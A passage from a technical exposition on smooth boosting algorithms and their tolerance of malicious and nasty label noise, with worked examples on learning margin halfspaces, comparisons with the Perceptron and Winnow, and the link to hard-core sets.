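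2. In a large enough sample, it is very likely that at most 4εm examples are corrupted. Their total weight is at most 4εm/(16εm) = ¼, so the weak learner succeeds in every round.
3. The booster therefore finishes with at most εm/4 training errors. At least half of the examples are clean, so the final hypothesis is wrong on at most a share ε/2 of them.
4. With only four inputs, a large sample shows the frequency of each one accurately, so the error under D is below ε.

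The booster would thus learn to error ε at noise rate 2ε, which exceeds the Kearns–Li limit of ε/(1 + ε), so no such booster can exist. The proof uses only the cap and the accuracy guarantee, so it covers any booster, including one that examines the data itself.

The constant of 64 is loose. For κ = 0.01, SmoothBoost's cap is 100/m, and the proof rules out only caps of 1.6/m or less. A simpler argument gives a better constant for boosters whose output depends only on the weak hypotheses' predictions. Suppose the cap is c/m and the weak learner returns the same hypothesis in every round, one that is wrong on exactly a (½ − γ)/c share of the examples. Its mistakes never hold more than ½ − γ of the weight, so the weak learner meets its guarantee each time. The booster cannot improve on this hypothesis by combining copies of it, so its training error is at least (½ − γ)/c. Reaching error κ therefore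 requires a cap of at least (½ − γ)/(κm). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, that is 40/m, so SmoothBoost's cap is at most 2.5 times higher than necessary.

### Why MadaBoost still fails on Long and Servedio's data

Long and Servedio proved that random label noise at any fixed rate can defeat every convex potential booster. Random flips are a weak form of malicious noise, so this result may seem to contradict the guarantee for smooth boosters. MadaBoost is the obvious test because it caps its raw weights at 1, but the theorem still covers its loss. Servedio calls MadaBoost perhaps the booster most similar to his own.

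The two results make different assumptions about the weak learner. On Long and Servedio's four examples, with 10 percent noise and dataset parameter γ = 0.03, MadaBoost's loss is lowest at the votes (3.1, 4.4), which misclassify both penalizers. The average raw weight at that point is 0.66, so the flipped labels can hold at most 0.1/0.66, or 15 percent, of the total weight, and they hold almost exactly that much. The cap limits the weight on flipped labels as intended, but the weak learner cannot tolerate 15 percent.

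This happens because the first coordinate is only 0.03 on the penalizers and the puller, which make up most of the data. These examples therefore contribute little to its advantage. The first coordinate is also wrong with full confidence on the flipped copy of the large-margin example, and that copy holds about 4 percent of the weight, enough to cancel everything the coordinate gains elsewhere.

Neither coordinate has any advantage at this point. An example's weight is the steepness of the loss at its margin, so the slope of the total loss along a coordinate is zero exactly when that coordinate's weighted agreement with the labels is zero. Both slopes are zero at the minimum, so the weak learner cannot return a useful hypothesis and the guarantee for smooth boosters does not apply.

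The two theorems also fix their quantities in different orders. Long and Servedio fix the noise rate first and then choose γ small enough to make the booster fail. Servedio fixes the weak learner first and then limits the noise to a rate it can withstand. For MadaBoost's loss, the calculation behind the earlier table of thresholds shows that the booster fails below γ = 0.037 at 10 percent noise and below γ = 0.0043 at 1 percent. When γ is small, the booster starts to fail at a noise rate of about 2.4γ.

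The guarantee for smooth boosters covers lower noise rates on the same data. The first coordinate keeps a positive advantage as long as the corrupted weight is below γ/(1 + γ). A training error below ½ rules out the failure, so κ can be just under ½. Noise rates up to nearly γ/2 are therefore safe, and both the safe rate and the failure rate are proportional to γ.

### Nasty noise

A nasty adversary chooses which examples to overwrite. This choice doesn't raise the bound of η/κ on their total weight, since the bound holds for any set of ηm examples. But the adversary can also remove clean examples, which might mislead the weak learner or distort the final error.

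A smooth booster can handle both problems. The weak learner already has to work on weightings that ignore some of the clean examples, so it can also handle their removal. On the original sample, before the attack, the final vote is wrong on fewer than κm of the clean examples that survived and, at worst, on all ηm that the adversary overwrote, so its error is below κ + η. The original sample was drawn at random from D, so if it is large relative to the complexity of the vote, the error on new data is not much higher. With κ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the bound κ + η is 11 percent, compared with 10.1 percent under malicious noise.

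Blanc and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. They prove that if an efficient algorithm learns a class under malicious noise for every distribution, then another efficient algorithm learns it under nasty noise at the same rate. If the first algorithm has error ε, the second has an error of at most about

ε(1 − η) + η.

This implies that smooth boosting turns a weak learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate η₀ into a strong learner that tolerates *nasty* noise at a rate proportional to η₀ε. The weak learner does not need to tolerate nasty noise itself.

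Their proof for arbitrary learners uses a weaker adversary as an intermediate step. This adversary must choose a corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn, by removing probability mass η from the clean distribution and adding the same amount elsewhere.

- The added part is no worse than malicious noise, because a malicious adversary could insert the same examples.
- The removed part leaves a different clean distribution. The learner works for every distribution, so it has error ε on what remains. Even if it is wrong on everything removed, its total error is at most ε(1 − η) + η.

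A theorem by Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant then shows that an adversary who sees the sample has little additional power if the learner collects a much larger sample and trains on a random part of it.

On clean data, a learner can make failure very unlikely by training on several separate batches and using a final batch to pick the best hypothesis. Blanc and colleagues show that this method can fail against a nasty adversary, which sees all the batches at once and can coordinate its corruptions across them. To make failure very unlikely in this setting, they instead shuffle the data, train one hypothesis on each batch, and use a randomly chosen hypothesis for each prediction.

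The general conversion requires far too many examples to be practical. Its sample size grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, so a learner that needed 1,000 examples would need on the order of a trillion, before counting other factors. The direct argument for smooth boosters avoids this increase.

### Learners for a single distribution

The equivalence between malicious and nasty noise can fail when the learner has to work for only one distribution. Blanc and colleagues prove this using a standard assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. For any number r, however large, they construct a class that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under the uniform distribution with malicious noise at some rate η. With nasty noise at rate η/r, no efficient algorithm can reach even 51 percent accuracy.

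The construction hides a secret key in the labels. On one part of the inputs, the labels form a codeword with every bit repeated many times. On the other part, the labels look random to anyone who does not know the key derived from that codeword.

A malicious adversary can add examples that contradict a bit, but it cannot choose which clean examples to remove, so the learner can see the contradiction and infer that the bit is unreliable. The code lets the learner recover a short list of possible codewords even when many bits are missing, and the learner can test each candidate on the other inputs. A nasty adversary can overwrite the bits themselves. Every codeword is mostly zeros, so the adversary only has to change the few ones to make the learner see all zeros, whatever the key.

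This result does not undermine the argument for smooth boosters. A smooth booster may need its weak learner to succeed only on κ-smooth distributions, but for any small set of examples, some of these distributions put no weight on that set. A weak learner that succeeds on all κ-smooth distributions can therefore also tolerate a nasty adversary removing such a set.

The gap between the two noise models is also limited for algorithms that ignore contradictions, meaning that adding both (x, +1) and (x, −1) to the sample does not change their output. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η for a fixed distribution, then an efficient algorithm with nearly the same error tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The rate halves because a malicious adversary needs two insertions to imitate one replacement, one to cancel the clean example and another to add the false one.

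SmoothBoost does not have this property, even if its weak learner does. After one round, the two examples in a contradictory pair usually have different measures, so they no longer cancel.

### The lowest possible error and the cost of reaching it

The error guaranteed for smooth boosting is several times the lowest error achievable under corruption. Two 2026 papers gave algorithms that reach this lowest error with randomized hypotheses. Most of these algorithms assume an *ERM oracle* (empirical risk minimization), a subroutine that finds the function in the class that disagrees with the fewest labels in a given dataset. Each call to the oracle then counts as one step of running time.

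Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise needs on the order of d/ε² examples and 1/ε oracle calls, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the excess over the lowest possible error. The same algorithm reaches 3η/2 under nasty noise, which is the lowest possible error for an algorithm that must work for every distribution. The general conversion from malicious to nasty noise turns an error of α into α(1 − η) + η, which is exactly 3η/2 when α is the best malicious error, η/(2(1 − η)). The conversion therefore cannot be improved to lose less accuracy.

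For a fixed distribution, the lowest error under nasty noise is η. Blanc's method for reaching it needs an extra sample of clean, unlabelled inputs, and nobody knew how to run it efficiently, even with an oracle. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem with an algorithm that needs both an oracle and clean unlabelled inputs.

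Running the oracle on the corrupted data can give an error of 2η, because the function it returns may disagree with a share η of the data, all of it clean, and may also be wrong on every example that the adversary removed. Blanc's approach considers every function c in the class as a possible target and estimates how much corruption would explain the data if c were true. It then looks for one randomized hypothesis whose error against each c exceeds that amount by at most ε. For the true target, this amount is only about η, so the hypothesis's error against it is at most about η + ε.

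Klivans and colleagues build this hypothesis in rounds. In each round, their algorithm assigns weights to the functions in the class and takes their weighted majority vote. It then shifts weight towards functions for which the vote's error would be high, relative to the corruption required, if they were the target. The final hypothesis picks one of the votes at random. The procedure resembles boosting, except that it reweights possible targets instead of examples.

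An oracle is a strong assumption, because finding the linear threshold function with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard in the worst case. Klivans and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm without an oracle, for classes that low-degree polynomials approximate well. It requires the clean inputs to follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. For a single linear threshold function of n features under a Gaussian, the running time is about n raised to the power 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, so the algorithm is efficient only in theory.

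| Algorithm | Corruption | Error, apart from ε | What it needs | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth boosting | malicious or nasty | a constant times η/η₀ | weak learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate η₀ | yes |
| Blanc | malicious | η/(2(1 − η)) | ERM oracle | given the oracle |
| Blanc | nasty, every distribution | 3η/2 | ERM oracle | given the oracle |
| Blanc | labels only | η | ERM oracle | given the oracle |
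| Blanc | nasty, fixed distribution | η | clean unlabelled inputs | no |
| Klivans and colleagues | nasty, fixed distribution | η | ERM oracle and clean unlabelled inputs | given the oracle |
| Klivans and colleagues | nasty, well-behaved fixed distribution | η | clean unlabelled inputs and low-degree polynomial approximation | for a fixed ε and a fixed polynomial degree |

Smooth boosting has the weakest error guarantee in the table, but it needs neither an oracle nor clean unlabelled inputs. Weak learning is often possible in polynomial time even when finding the best function in the class is not.

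## A worked case: learning halfspaces with a margin from corrupted data

A *halfspace*, or linear threshold function, labels an input x with the sign of u·x, the sum of x's coordinates, each multiplied by a fixed weight from u. Finding the best halfspace for corrupted data can be very hard, but a useful weak hypothesis can be computed with a single weighted average. Servedio combined that average with SmoothBoost and worked out how much malicious noise the resulting algorithm tolerates.

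### The learning problem

Each input is a vector with n coordinates and length at most R. The learner does not know u. Servedio assumes that |u·x| ≥ ξ > 0 for every input x that D can produce, so every clean input is at least ξ/‖u‖ from the boundary. This gap is a property of the clean data, unlike the margin y·f(x) of a vote, which depends on what the booster has learned.

Rescaling u or the inputs changes ξ without changing the problem, so the quantity that matters is the *relative margin*

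ρ = ξ / (R‖u‖).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |u·x| never exceeds R‖u‖, so ρ is at most 1. If ρ = 0.1, every clean input lies at least R/10 from the boundary.

Corrupted examples don't have to respect the gap. The adversary can place them on the boundary or anywhere else within length R, with either label. (The learner can discard longer inputs on sight.)

### Averaging as a weak learner

Given a weighting D of the sample, the weak learner has two steps:

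1. Multiply each input by its label and take the weighted average, z = Σⱼ D(j)yⱼxⱼ.
2. Return the hypothesis h(x) = z·x / (R‖z‖).

For a clean example, the vector yx lies on the same side of the boundary as u, so the average of many such vectors tends to point roughly towards u. Dividing by R‖z‖ keeps h(x) between −1 and 1.

The advantage of h depends only on the length of z. An advantage is half the weighted average of yⱼh(xⱼ), which here equals

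½ · Σⱼ D(j)yⱼ(z·xⱼ) / (R‖z‖) = ½ · (z·z) / (R‖z‖) = ‖z‖ / (2R).

It remains to show that corrupted examples cannot make z too short. The length of z is at least z·u/‖u‖, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. In the sum z·u = Σⱼ D(j)yⱼ(u·xⱼ), the term yⱼ(u·xⱼ) is at least ξ for a clean example and at least −R‖u‖ for a corrupted one. If the corrupted examples hold a share β of the weight, then

z·u ≥ (1 − β)ξ − βR‖u‖.

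Dividing by 2R‖u‖ gives an advantage of at least ½ · [(1 − β)ρ − β]. Suppose β is at most ρ/4. Because ρ is at most 1, the first term in the brackets is at least ¾ρ, and the second subtracts at most ¼ρ. The advantage is therefore at least

ρ/4 = ξ / (4R‖u‖).

On clean data the same calculation gives ρ/2, so this much corruption reduces the guaranteed advantage by at most half. The guarantee disappears when β reaches ρ/(1 + ρ), and the learner can then fail completely. For example, let the target be the sign of the second coordinate, and put equal weight on clean positive examples at (0.995, 0.1) and (−0.995, 0.1). Their average is (0, 0.1). A corrupted example at (0, −1) labeled +1 contributes ten times as much in the opposite direction, so giving it 1/11 of the weight makes z exactly zero. In general, one corrupted example can cancel 1/ρ clean ones.

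### Other ways of measuring length

Servedio's learner also works with the p-norm, ‖x‖ₚ = (Σᵢ|xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), for any p from 2 to infinity. The bound on the inputs becomes ‖x‖ₚ ≤ R, and the q-norm of u replaces its length, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The learner still computes z, but it predicts with the vector w with coordinates sign(zᵢ)|zᵢ|^(p−1) and divides by R‖w‖_q. With Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz, the advantage equals ‖z‖ₚ/(2R), and the rest of the proof holds with ρ = ξ/(R‖u‖_q).

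Larger values of p increase the influence of the largest coordinates of z. In the limit p = ∞, the learner can predict with the single feature that agrees best with the weighted labels. R then bounds the largest coordinate of an input, and the length of u is the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

The best choice of p depends on the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 features, all +1 or −1, and the target is a majority vote over three of them. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) gives ρ = 1/(√1000 · √3) ≈ 0.018, while p = ∞ gives ρ = 1/3. Now suppose instead that the target gives weight +1 or −1 to all 1,000 features, but only three features are non-zero in any input. The Euclidean norm still gives ρ ≈ 0.018, but p = ∞ now gives only 0.001.

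### The complete algorithm

To reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner draws m examples and runs SmoothBoost on them with the averaging learner. The settings are κ = ε/4, γ = ρ/4 and θ = γ/(2 + γ). With this κ, smooth boosting tolerates malicious noise at one eighth of ε times the corrupted weight that the weak learner can withstand. That weight is ρ/4 here, so the limit is

ερ/32 = εξ / (32R‖u‖).

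With at least (96/(ερ)) · ln(2/δ) examples, the averaging learner is very likely to return an advantage of at least ρ/4 in every round.

Every weak hypothesis is a linear function of x, so their average f is linear too. However many rounds the booster runs, its output is a single halfspace, described by n numbers. Its margin exceeds θ, which is about ρ/8, on all but a share ε/2 of the clean examples. Servedio applies a general theorem about linear functions with large margins and obtains a sample size on the order of

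(R‖u‖ / (ξε))² = 1/(ρε)²,

up to logarithmic factors. The number of features enters only through a logarithm.

The table gives the tolerated noise rate and SmoothBoost's bound on the number of rounds for several settings.

| Error ε | Relative margin ρ | Tolerated noise rate | Kearns–Li limit | Bound on rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.16% | 9.1% | 5,500 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.031% | 9.1% | 130,000 |
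| 10% | 0.01 | 0.0031% | 9.1% | 12.8 million |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.0031% | 0.99% | 1.3 million |

In the second row, R‖u‖ = 1 and ξ = ε = 0.1. The algorithm tolerates about one corrupted example in 3,200, which is about 1/290 of the general limit. A margin alone does not raise that limit. In the four-input problem that Servedio used to prove SmoothBoost's cap optimal, ρ equals 1 for p = ∞, and the Kearns–Li bound still applies.

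Much of the factor of 290 comes from slack in the general proof. With a very large sample and a corrupted weight close to ρ/(1 + ρ), the tolerated rate is about 0.9 percent, but the guaranteed advantage shrinks towards zero and the number of rounds grows without limit. The remaining factor of about ten comes from averaging, since one corrupted example can cancel ten clean ones.

The sample size bound also has large constants. Here 1/(ρε)² is only 10,000, but the margin theorem with its published constants would require more than a trillion examples. That figure is an upper bound from a general-purpose theorem and is a poor guide to how many examples the algorithm would need in practice.

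### Perceptron and Winnow

The Perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, achieves almost the same bounds without boosting. It starts with w = 0 and reads the examples one at a time. Whenever the sign of w·x differs from the label y, it adds yx to w.

Suppose it makes M mistakes, K of them on corrupted examples. A mistake on a clean example raises w·u by at least ξ, and a mistake on a corrupted one lowers it by at most R‖u‖. Each mistake raises ‖w‖² by at most R², so ‖w‖ is at most R√M. Since w·u cannot exceed ‖w‖‖u‖, dividing by R‖u‖ gives

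(M − K)ρ − K ≤ √M, and therefore M ≤ 1/ρ² + 2(1 + ρ)K/ρ.

For ρ = 0.1, the Perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes on clean data, plus 22 for each corrupted example. The factor of 1/ρ appears because, as in the averaging learner, one corrupted example can undo the progress from 1/ρ clean ones.

A 1998 theorem by Auer and Cesa-Bianchi converts such a mistake bound into a PAC guarantee. If every corrupted example adds at most B mistakes, the converted algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate ε/(2B). When B is proportional to 1/ρ, this rate is proportional to ερ, as for SmoothBoost. The leading term of the sample size, B²/ε², also matches. The constant in the noise rate is better. With B = 22 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm tolerates a rate of 0.23 percent, about seven times the rate Servedio proved for boosting.

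Winnow multiplies its weights by a factor after a mistake instead of adding to them, which suits targets with few relevant features. It corresponds to p = ∞, just as the Perceptron corresponds to p = 2, and Servedio's algorithm also matches Winnow's bounds.

Servedio had earlier combined the averaging learner with AdaBoost. That algorithm needed about as many examples as the Perceptron on clean data, but it did not appear to tolerate malicious noise. With capped weights, boosting matched the Perceptron and Winnow but did not outperform them. The practical advantage of boosting with capped weights is that one can replace the weak learner and keep the rest of the argument, which later work did in two ways.

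### Removing coordinated outliers

The adversary does the most damage to an average by making all the corrupted examples pull in the same direction. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, use this coordination to detect the corrupted examples. They don't assume a margin, but they assume the clean inputs follow a well-behaved distribution.

In the simplest case, the clean inputs are uniform on the unit sphere. The average of (w·x)² over clean examples is then close to 1/n in every direction w. The algorithm finds the direction in which this average is largest over the whole sample. If that average exceeds 10(log m)/n, the algorithm deletes every example with (w·x)² ≥ 10(log m)/n and searches again. Each pass deletes at least 4m(log m)/n corrupted examples and at most 6n log m clean ones. When m is much larger than n², nearly all the deleted examples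 are corrupted.

The adversary's remaining examples can't pull far in any one direction. If they make up a share η of what is left, they shift the average by at most about √(η(log m)/n). The clean average points towards u with a length of about 1/√n, so the relative error is about √(η log m), and n appears only inside the logarithm. Averaging after the clean-up therefore reaches error ε at noise rates up to the order of

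ε² / log(n/ε).

The best earlier rate for this distribution was about ε/(n log(n/ε))^(1/4), which shrinks much faster than the new rate as n grows but has one fewer factor of ε. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.1 the new rate is higher only once inputs have tens of millions of coordinates.

The second result covers *isotropic log-concave* distributions, which have mean zero, unit variance in every direction, and a density whose logarithm is concave. Examples include Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes, suitably rescaled. For these distributions, the average can classify poorly even on clean data, but it still has some advantage over random guessing. Klivans, Long and Servedio therefore use outlier removal plus averaging as a weak learner inside a smooth booster.

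The booster's reweighting makes outlier removal harder, because it can multiply the corrupted share by 1/ε and distort the distribution of the clean inputs. Smoothness limits both effects. No region's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/ε, and because log-concave distributions have light tails, the variance of the reweighted clean inputs in any direction is at most on the order of log²(1/ε). The tolerated noise rate is on the order of ε³/log²(n/ε), where the extra factor of ε comes from the boosting. The guaranteed advantage is only about ε²/n, up to a logarithmic factor, so SmoothBoost's bound on the number of rounds would grow roughly as n²/ε⁵.

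### A weak learner that does not train on the data

Averaging is vulnerable to the adversary because every corrupted example moves the average. In *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, Long and Servedio (2011) avoid this by generating hypotheses at random and using the data only to choose among them. They scale the problem so that R = ‖u‖ = 1, which makes their margin equal to ρ.

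A random halfspace whose direction is within 90 degrees of u classifies any given clean input correctly with probability at least ½ + ρ/π. The weak learner draws k random halfspaces, with k about log(1/ρ), and takes their majority vote. The chance that all k directions are within 90 degrees of u is 2⁻ᵏ, which is small but not negligible. When they are, the majority vote's expected advantage is on the order of ρ√k, because a majority of k slightly biased coins is more biased than one coin. The learner repeats the draw enough times to make a good majority vote likely, then keeps the one that is most accurate on the weighted sample.

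With MadaBoost as the smooth booster, this algorithm tolerates malicious noise up to the order of

ερ · √log(1/ρ).

The improvement is mainly of theoretical interest. The square-root factor is only 2.6 for ρ = 0.001, and the proof's leading constant is about 1/10,000, compared with Servedio's 1/32. Long and Servedio did not try to optimise their constant, but with its current value, their guaranteed rate exceeds Servedio's only for astronomically small margins. The final hypothesis is also a vote over votes, and they left open whether a single halfspace could do as well.

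They also proved that minimising a convex loss cannot achieve the extra factor. Their counterexample has two clean inputs, both labelled +1. One is rare, at about (ρ, 0) with probability 2ε, and the other is common, at (0, 1). The adversary inserts the false examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, both labelled −1.

The learner chooses a weight vector v = (v₁, v₂). At v₁ = 0, raising v₁ reduces the loss on the clean examples at the rare input at a rate proportional to about 2ερ, and increases the loss on the false examples at (1, 0) at a rate proportional to η/2. Every convex loss of the usual kind has the same slope for both groups at this point, so the larger of these two quantities determines the sign of v₁ at the minimum. If η exceeds about 4ερ, that sign is negative, and the learner misclassifies the rare input, which gives an error of 2ε. A standard penalty on the size of the weights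 does not help, because it is flat at v₁ = 0.

Long and Servedio state the theorem for a noise rate of 16ερ so that it covers samples of every size. For ε = ρ = 0.1, that rate is 16 percent, which is above the Kearns–Li limit, so the theorem adds nothing. In a very large sample, however, the same construction makes a convex loss fail once the noise rate reaches about 3.9 percent.

### Noise rates in 2025 and 2026

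More recent algorithms assume both a margin and a well-behaved distribution. The table shows how the tolerated noise rate depends on these assumptions. It omits constants and logarithmic conditions on ρ.

| Efficient algorithm | Margin | Clean inputs | Tolerated malicious noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothBoost with averaging | ρ | any | ερ |
| Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2017) | none | isotropic log-concave | ε |
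| Talwar (2020) | ρ | mixture of log-concave distributions | ρ |
| Shen | ρ | mixture of log-concave distributions | a constant |

Shen (2024, current version February 2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, gave the first efficient algorithm that tolerates a noise rate independent of both ε and ρ. It lowers the weights of examples that create excess variance in some direction, then minimises a weighted convex loss. The tolerated rate is 2⁻³², about one corrupted example in 4.3 billion. At ε = ρ = 0.1, SmoothBoost's proven rate is more than a million times higher. The guarantee also requires a margin of at least 16 · log(2/ε)/√n, so a margin of 0.1 at ε = 0.1 needs about 230,000 features. Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, extend the result to targets with few relevant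 features, using a sample size that grows only with the logarithm of n.

The tolerated noise rate can stay constant as ε shrinks, despite the Kearns–Li limit, because Shen's assumptions rule out the isolated inputs used to prove that limit. As *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) explains, the proof uses an input with probability ε and has the adversary match each clean copy of it with a false one, which is possible when η = (1 − η)ε. Under Shen's assumptions, nearly every clean input has many others at a similar distance from any candidate boundary.

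In *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, Li (2026) traces Shen's tiny constant to the variance test, which an adversary can evade by placing false examples far out, where a few clean ones already lie. Testing higher moments raises the tolerated rate, though it remains well below ½, and the running time grows exponentially with the order of the moments.

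For Gaussian inputs and no margin, the polynomial-based algorithm of Klivans and colleagues comes closest to the noise rates possible in principle. It guarantees an error of η + ε, while earlier efficient algorithms guaranteed 2η + ε at best. But for a total error of 10 percent at a noise rate of 9 percent, its running time would be n raised to a power on the order of 10,000.

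## Other smooth boosters and what smoothness costs

SmoothBoost caps each example's weight at 1/(κm), but this requires a number of rounds proportional to 1/κ. Other boosters keep the same cap by different means, and some need far fewer rounds. The oldest of these methods comes from complexity theory, where it was used to find the inputs that make a function hard to compute.

### Hard-core sets

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. Suppose every circuit of size s gets a function f wrong on at least 1 percent of inputs. Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that some particular inputs are then hard for all of these circuits, even though different circuits could fail on different inputs. Skorski (2015), in *Nonuniform Indistinguishability and Unpredictability Hardcore Lemmas*, describes these inputs as a very hard "kernel" inside a moderately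 hard problem.

A set H of inputs is *hard-core* for f if every circuit up to some smaller size s′ agrees with f on at most a ½ + γ fraction of H, so small circuits do barely better on H than a coin flip. Impagliazzo's theorem guarantees a hard-core set containing a constant fraction of all inputs, for s′ on the order of γ²s.

Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio noticed that a smooth booster can find such a set. Treat all N inputs as a training sample labelled by f, and set κ to 1 percent:

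1. In each round, the weak learner looks for a circuit of size s′ that has an advantage of more than γ under the current distribution.
2. If it found one in every round, the booster's majority vote would agree with f on more than 99 percent of inputs.
3. A vote over T small circuits is itself a circuit, of size roughly T · s′. If this is below s, the vote contradicts the assumption that f is hard.
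4. In some round, therefore, no such circuit exists. The distribution in that round is hard-core, and the cap of 1/(κN) spreads it over at least 1 percent of the inputs.

One can turn this distribution into a set by including each input independently with probability equal to its measure. The set is very likely to be large enough, and every small circuit performs about as well on it as on the distribution.

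*The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections* (Barak, Hardt and Kale, 2009) names two properties a booster needs for this argument. It must keep its distributions smooth, so that the hard-core set is large, and finish in few rounds, so that s′ is not much smaller than s. AdaBoost finishes in few rounds, but the distribution that defeats its weak learner may put nearly all its weight on a few inputs. Both properties are also useful when the data are corrupted.

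### MadaBoost: truncated AdaBoost weights

MadaBoost is the simplest modification of AdaBoost that respects the cap. In 2000, Watanabe and Domingo, in *MadaBoost*, kept AdaBoost's update but never let an example's weight exceed its starting value. Let B(j) be the product of all the factors exp(αₜ) and exp(−αₜ) that AdaBoost would have applied to example j, before any rescaling. MadaBoost uses the measure

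M(j) = min(1, B(j)).

As in SmoothBoost, an example that has been misclassified many times keeps a measure of 1 until enough correct votes offset the mistakes. Stopping once the average measure falls below κ guarantees both the bound on training error and the cap on example weights.

Watanabe and Domingo wanted a booster that could draw new examples from D in every round instead of fixing a sample in advance. Accept-or-reject sampling makes this practical for their booster, as it does for SmoothBoost. They show that with AdaBoost's weights, the expected wait for one accepted example can be exponential in 1/γ.

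Their proof that the method works covers only a variant, MB:½, which updates the weights as if each hypothesis had about half its actual advantage. It also assumes that the advantages never increase from one round to the next. If a hypothesis is better than its predecessor, the booster can use the predecessor's advantage instead, but then gains nothing from the improvement. The bound on the number of rounds is on the order of 1/(κγ²), like SmoothBoost's.

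Watanabe and Domingo also proved that MadaBoost can tolerate random classification noise if the weak learner uses its data only to estimate probabilities. The booster divides the inputs into groups with nearly equal weights, which lets it convert each probability under the reweighted distribution into several probabilities under D. It then corrects each estimate for the label noise. The conversion divides by the average measure, so small errors would grow enormously if that average could approach zero. This proof therefore also depends on the floor of κ.

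Long and Servedio's theorem still holds, because it concerns a booster that fits the flipped labels directly. The correction works only for uniform noise, not adversarial noise.

### Gavinsky's adaptive booster

SmoothBoost must be given γ in advance, and γ can be no larger than any hypothesis's advantage. A booster is *adaptive* if it doesn't need γ and benefits from each hypothesis according to that hypothesis's actual advantage. AdaBoost is adaptive, and MadaBoost is only partly so. Gavinsky's 2003 paper, *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning*, presented AdaFlat, which he believed to be the first booster that is both smooth and fully adaptive.

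AdaFlat modifies Impagliazzo's construction. Each example's score N is its label times the weighted vote so far. The example's measure is 1 if N is at most 0, 1 − N if N is between 0 and 1, and 0 if N is at least 1. The booster therefore ignores an example once N reaches 1, although later hypotheses that misclassify it can bring N back below 1. A hypothesis hₜ with advantage γₜ gets a voting weight of 2μₜγₜ, where μₜ is the average measure.

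This vote comes from a short calculation. Gavinsky defines a reward for each example whose slope equals its measure. The reward is 0 at N = 0 and never exceeds ½. Adding a hypothesis with vote a raises the average reward by at least

2aγₜμₜ − a²/2,

which is largest at a = 2μₜγₜ, where it equals 2γₜ²μₜ². While the training error is at least κ, the average measure μₜ is also at least κ, because every misclassified example has measure 1. The total reward cannot exceed ½, so the number of rounds satisfies

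T ≤ 1 / (4κ² · average of γₜ²).

For κ = 0.05 and a constant advantage of 0.1, AdaFlat's bound is 10,000 rounds, more than twice SmoothBoost's 4,200. If one hypothesis in ten instead has an advantage of only 0.01, AdaFlat's bound rises to about 11,100, but SmoothBoost has to run with γ = 0.01, which raises its bound to about 402,000.

The factor of 1/κ² makes AdaFlat slow at high accuracy. Gavinsky addresses this with a *tandem*, in which AdaFlat reaches a fixed moderate accuracy and then serves as the weak learner for another booster. The tandem needs on the order of log(1/κ) divided by the average γₜ² rounds, but its cap is higher by logarithmic factors and it outputs a vote over votes. Hatano (2006), in *Smooth Boosting Using an Information-Based Criterion*, proposed GiniBoost, a single adaptive booster with the optimal cap and on the order of 1/(κγ²) rounds. He listed as an open problem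 whether one adaptive booster could combine that cap with only log(1/κ)/γ² rounds.

### Projecting back onto the smooth distributions

Barak and colleagues achieve the low round count without a tandem, by giving up adaptivity. SmoothBoost has to stop when the average measure falls below κ. Their booster raises the average back to κ and continues. It extends Kale's 2007 algorithm and works as follows:

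1. Start every example at measure κ.
2. Divide by the total and run the weak learner, which returns a hypothesis with predictions of +1 or −1.
3. Multiply the measure of every correctly classified example by 1 − γ. Leave the misclassified examples unchanged.
4. Multiply all the measures by a common factor c, and replace any result above 1 by 1. Choose the smallest c that brings the total back to κm.
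5. After a fixed number of rounds, output the majority vote.

Step 4 is a *Bregman projection*. It replaces the updated measure N by the closest measure M with an average of at least κ, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(M‖N) = Σⱼ [M(j) · ln(M(j)/N(j)) + N(j) − M(j)].

Near the solution, slightly raising the measure of any unclipped example increases the divergence by ln c per unit, so shifting measure between two such examples does not reduce it. Raising the measure of a clipped example would increase the divergence less, but that measure is already at its maximum of 1. Scaling and clipping therefore restores the total with the smallest possible divergence.

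#### One round with five examples

With five examples, κ = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, the measures must add up to 3, and no example may have more than a third of the weight. This κ is far too large for real use, but with so few examples it keeps the cap low enough to show the clipping. In the round shown, the weak hypothesis misclassifies examples 1 and 5, which together hold 40 percent of the weight, the most that an advantage of 0.1 allows.

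| Example | Measure before | Prediction | After the update | Scaled by 1.064 | Scaled by 1.099 and clipped | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | wrong | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.297 |
| 3 | 0.60 | right | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 0.30 | right | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.20 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.073 |
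| Total | 3.00 | | 2.82 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.000 |

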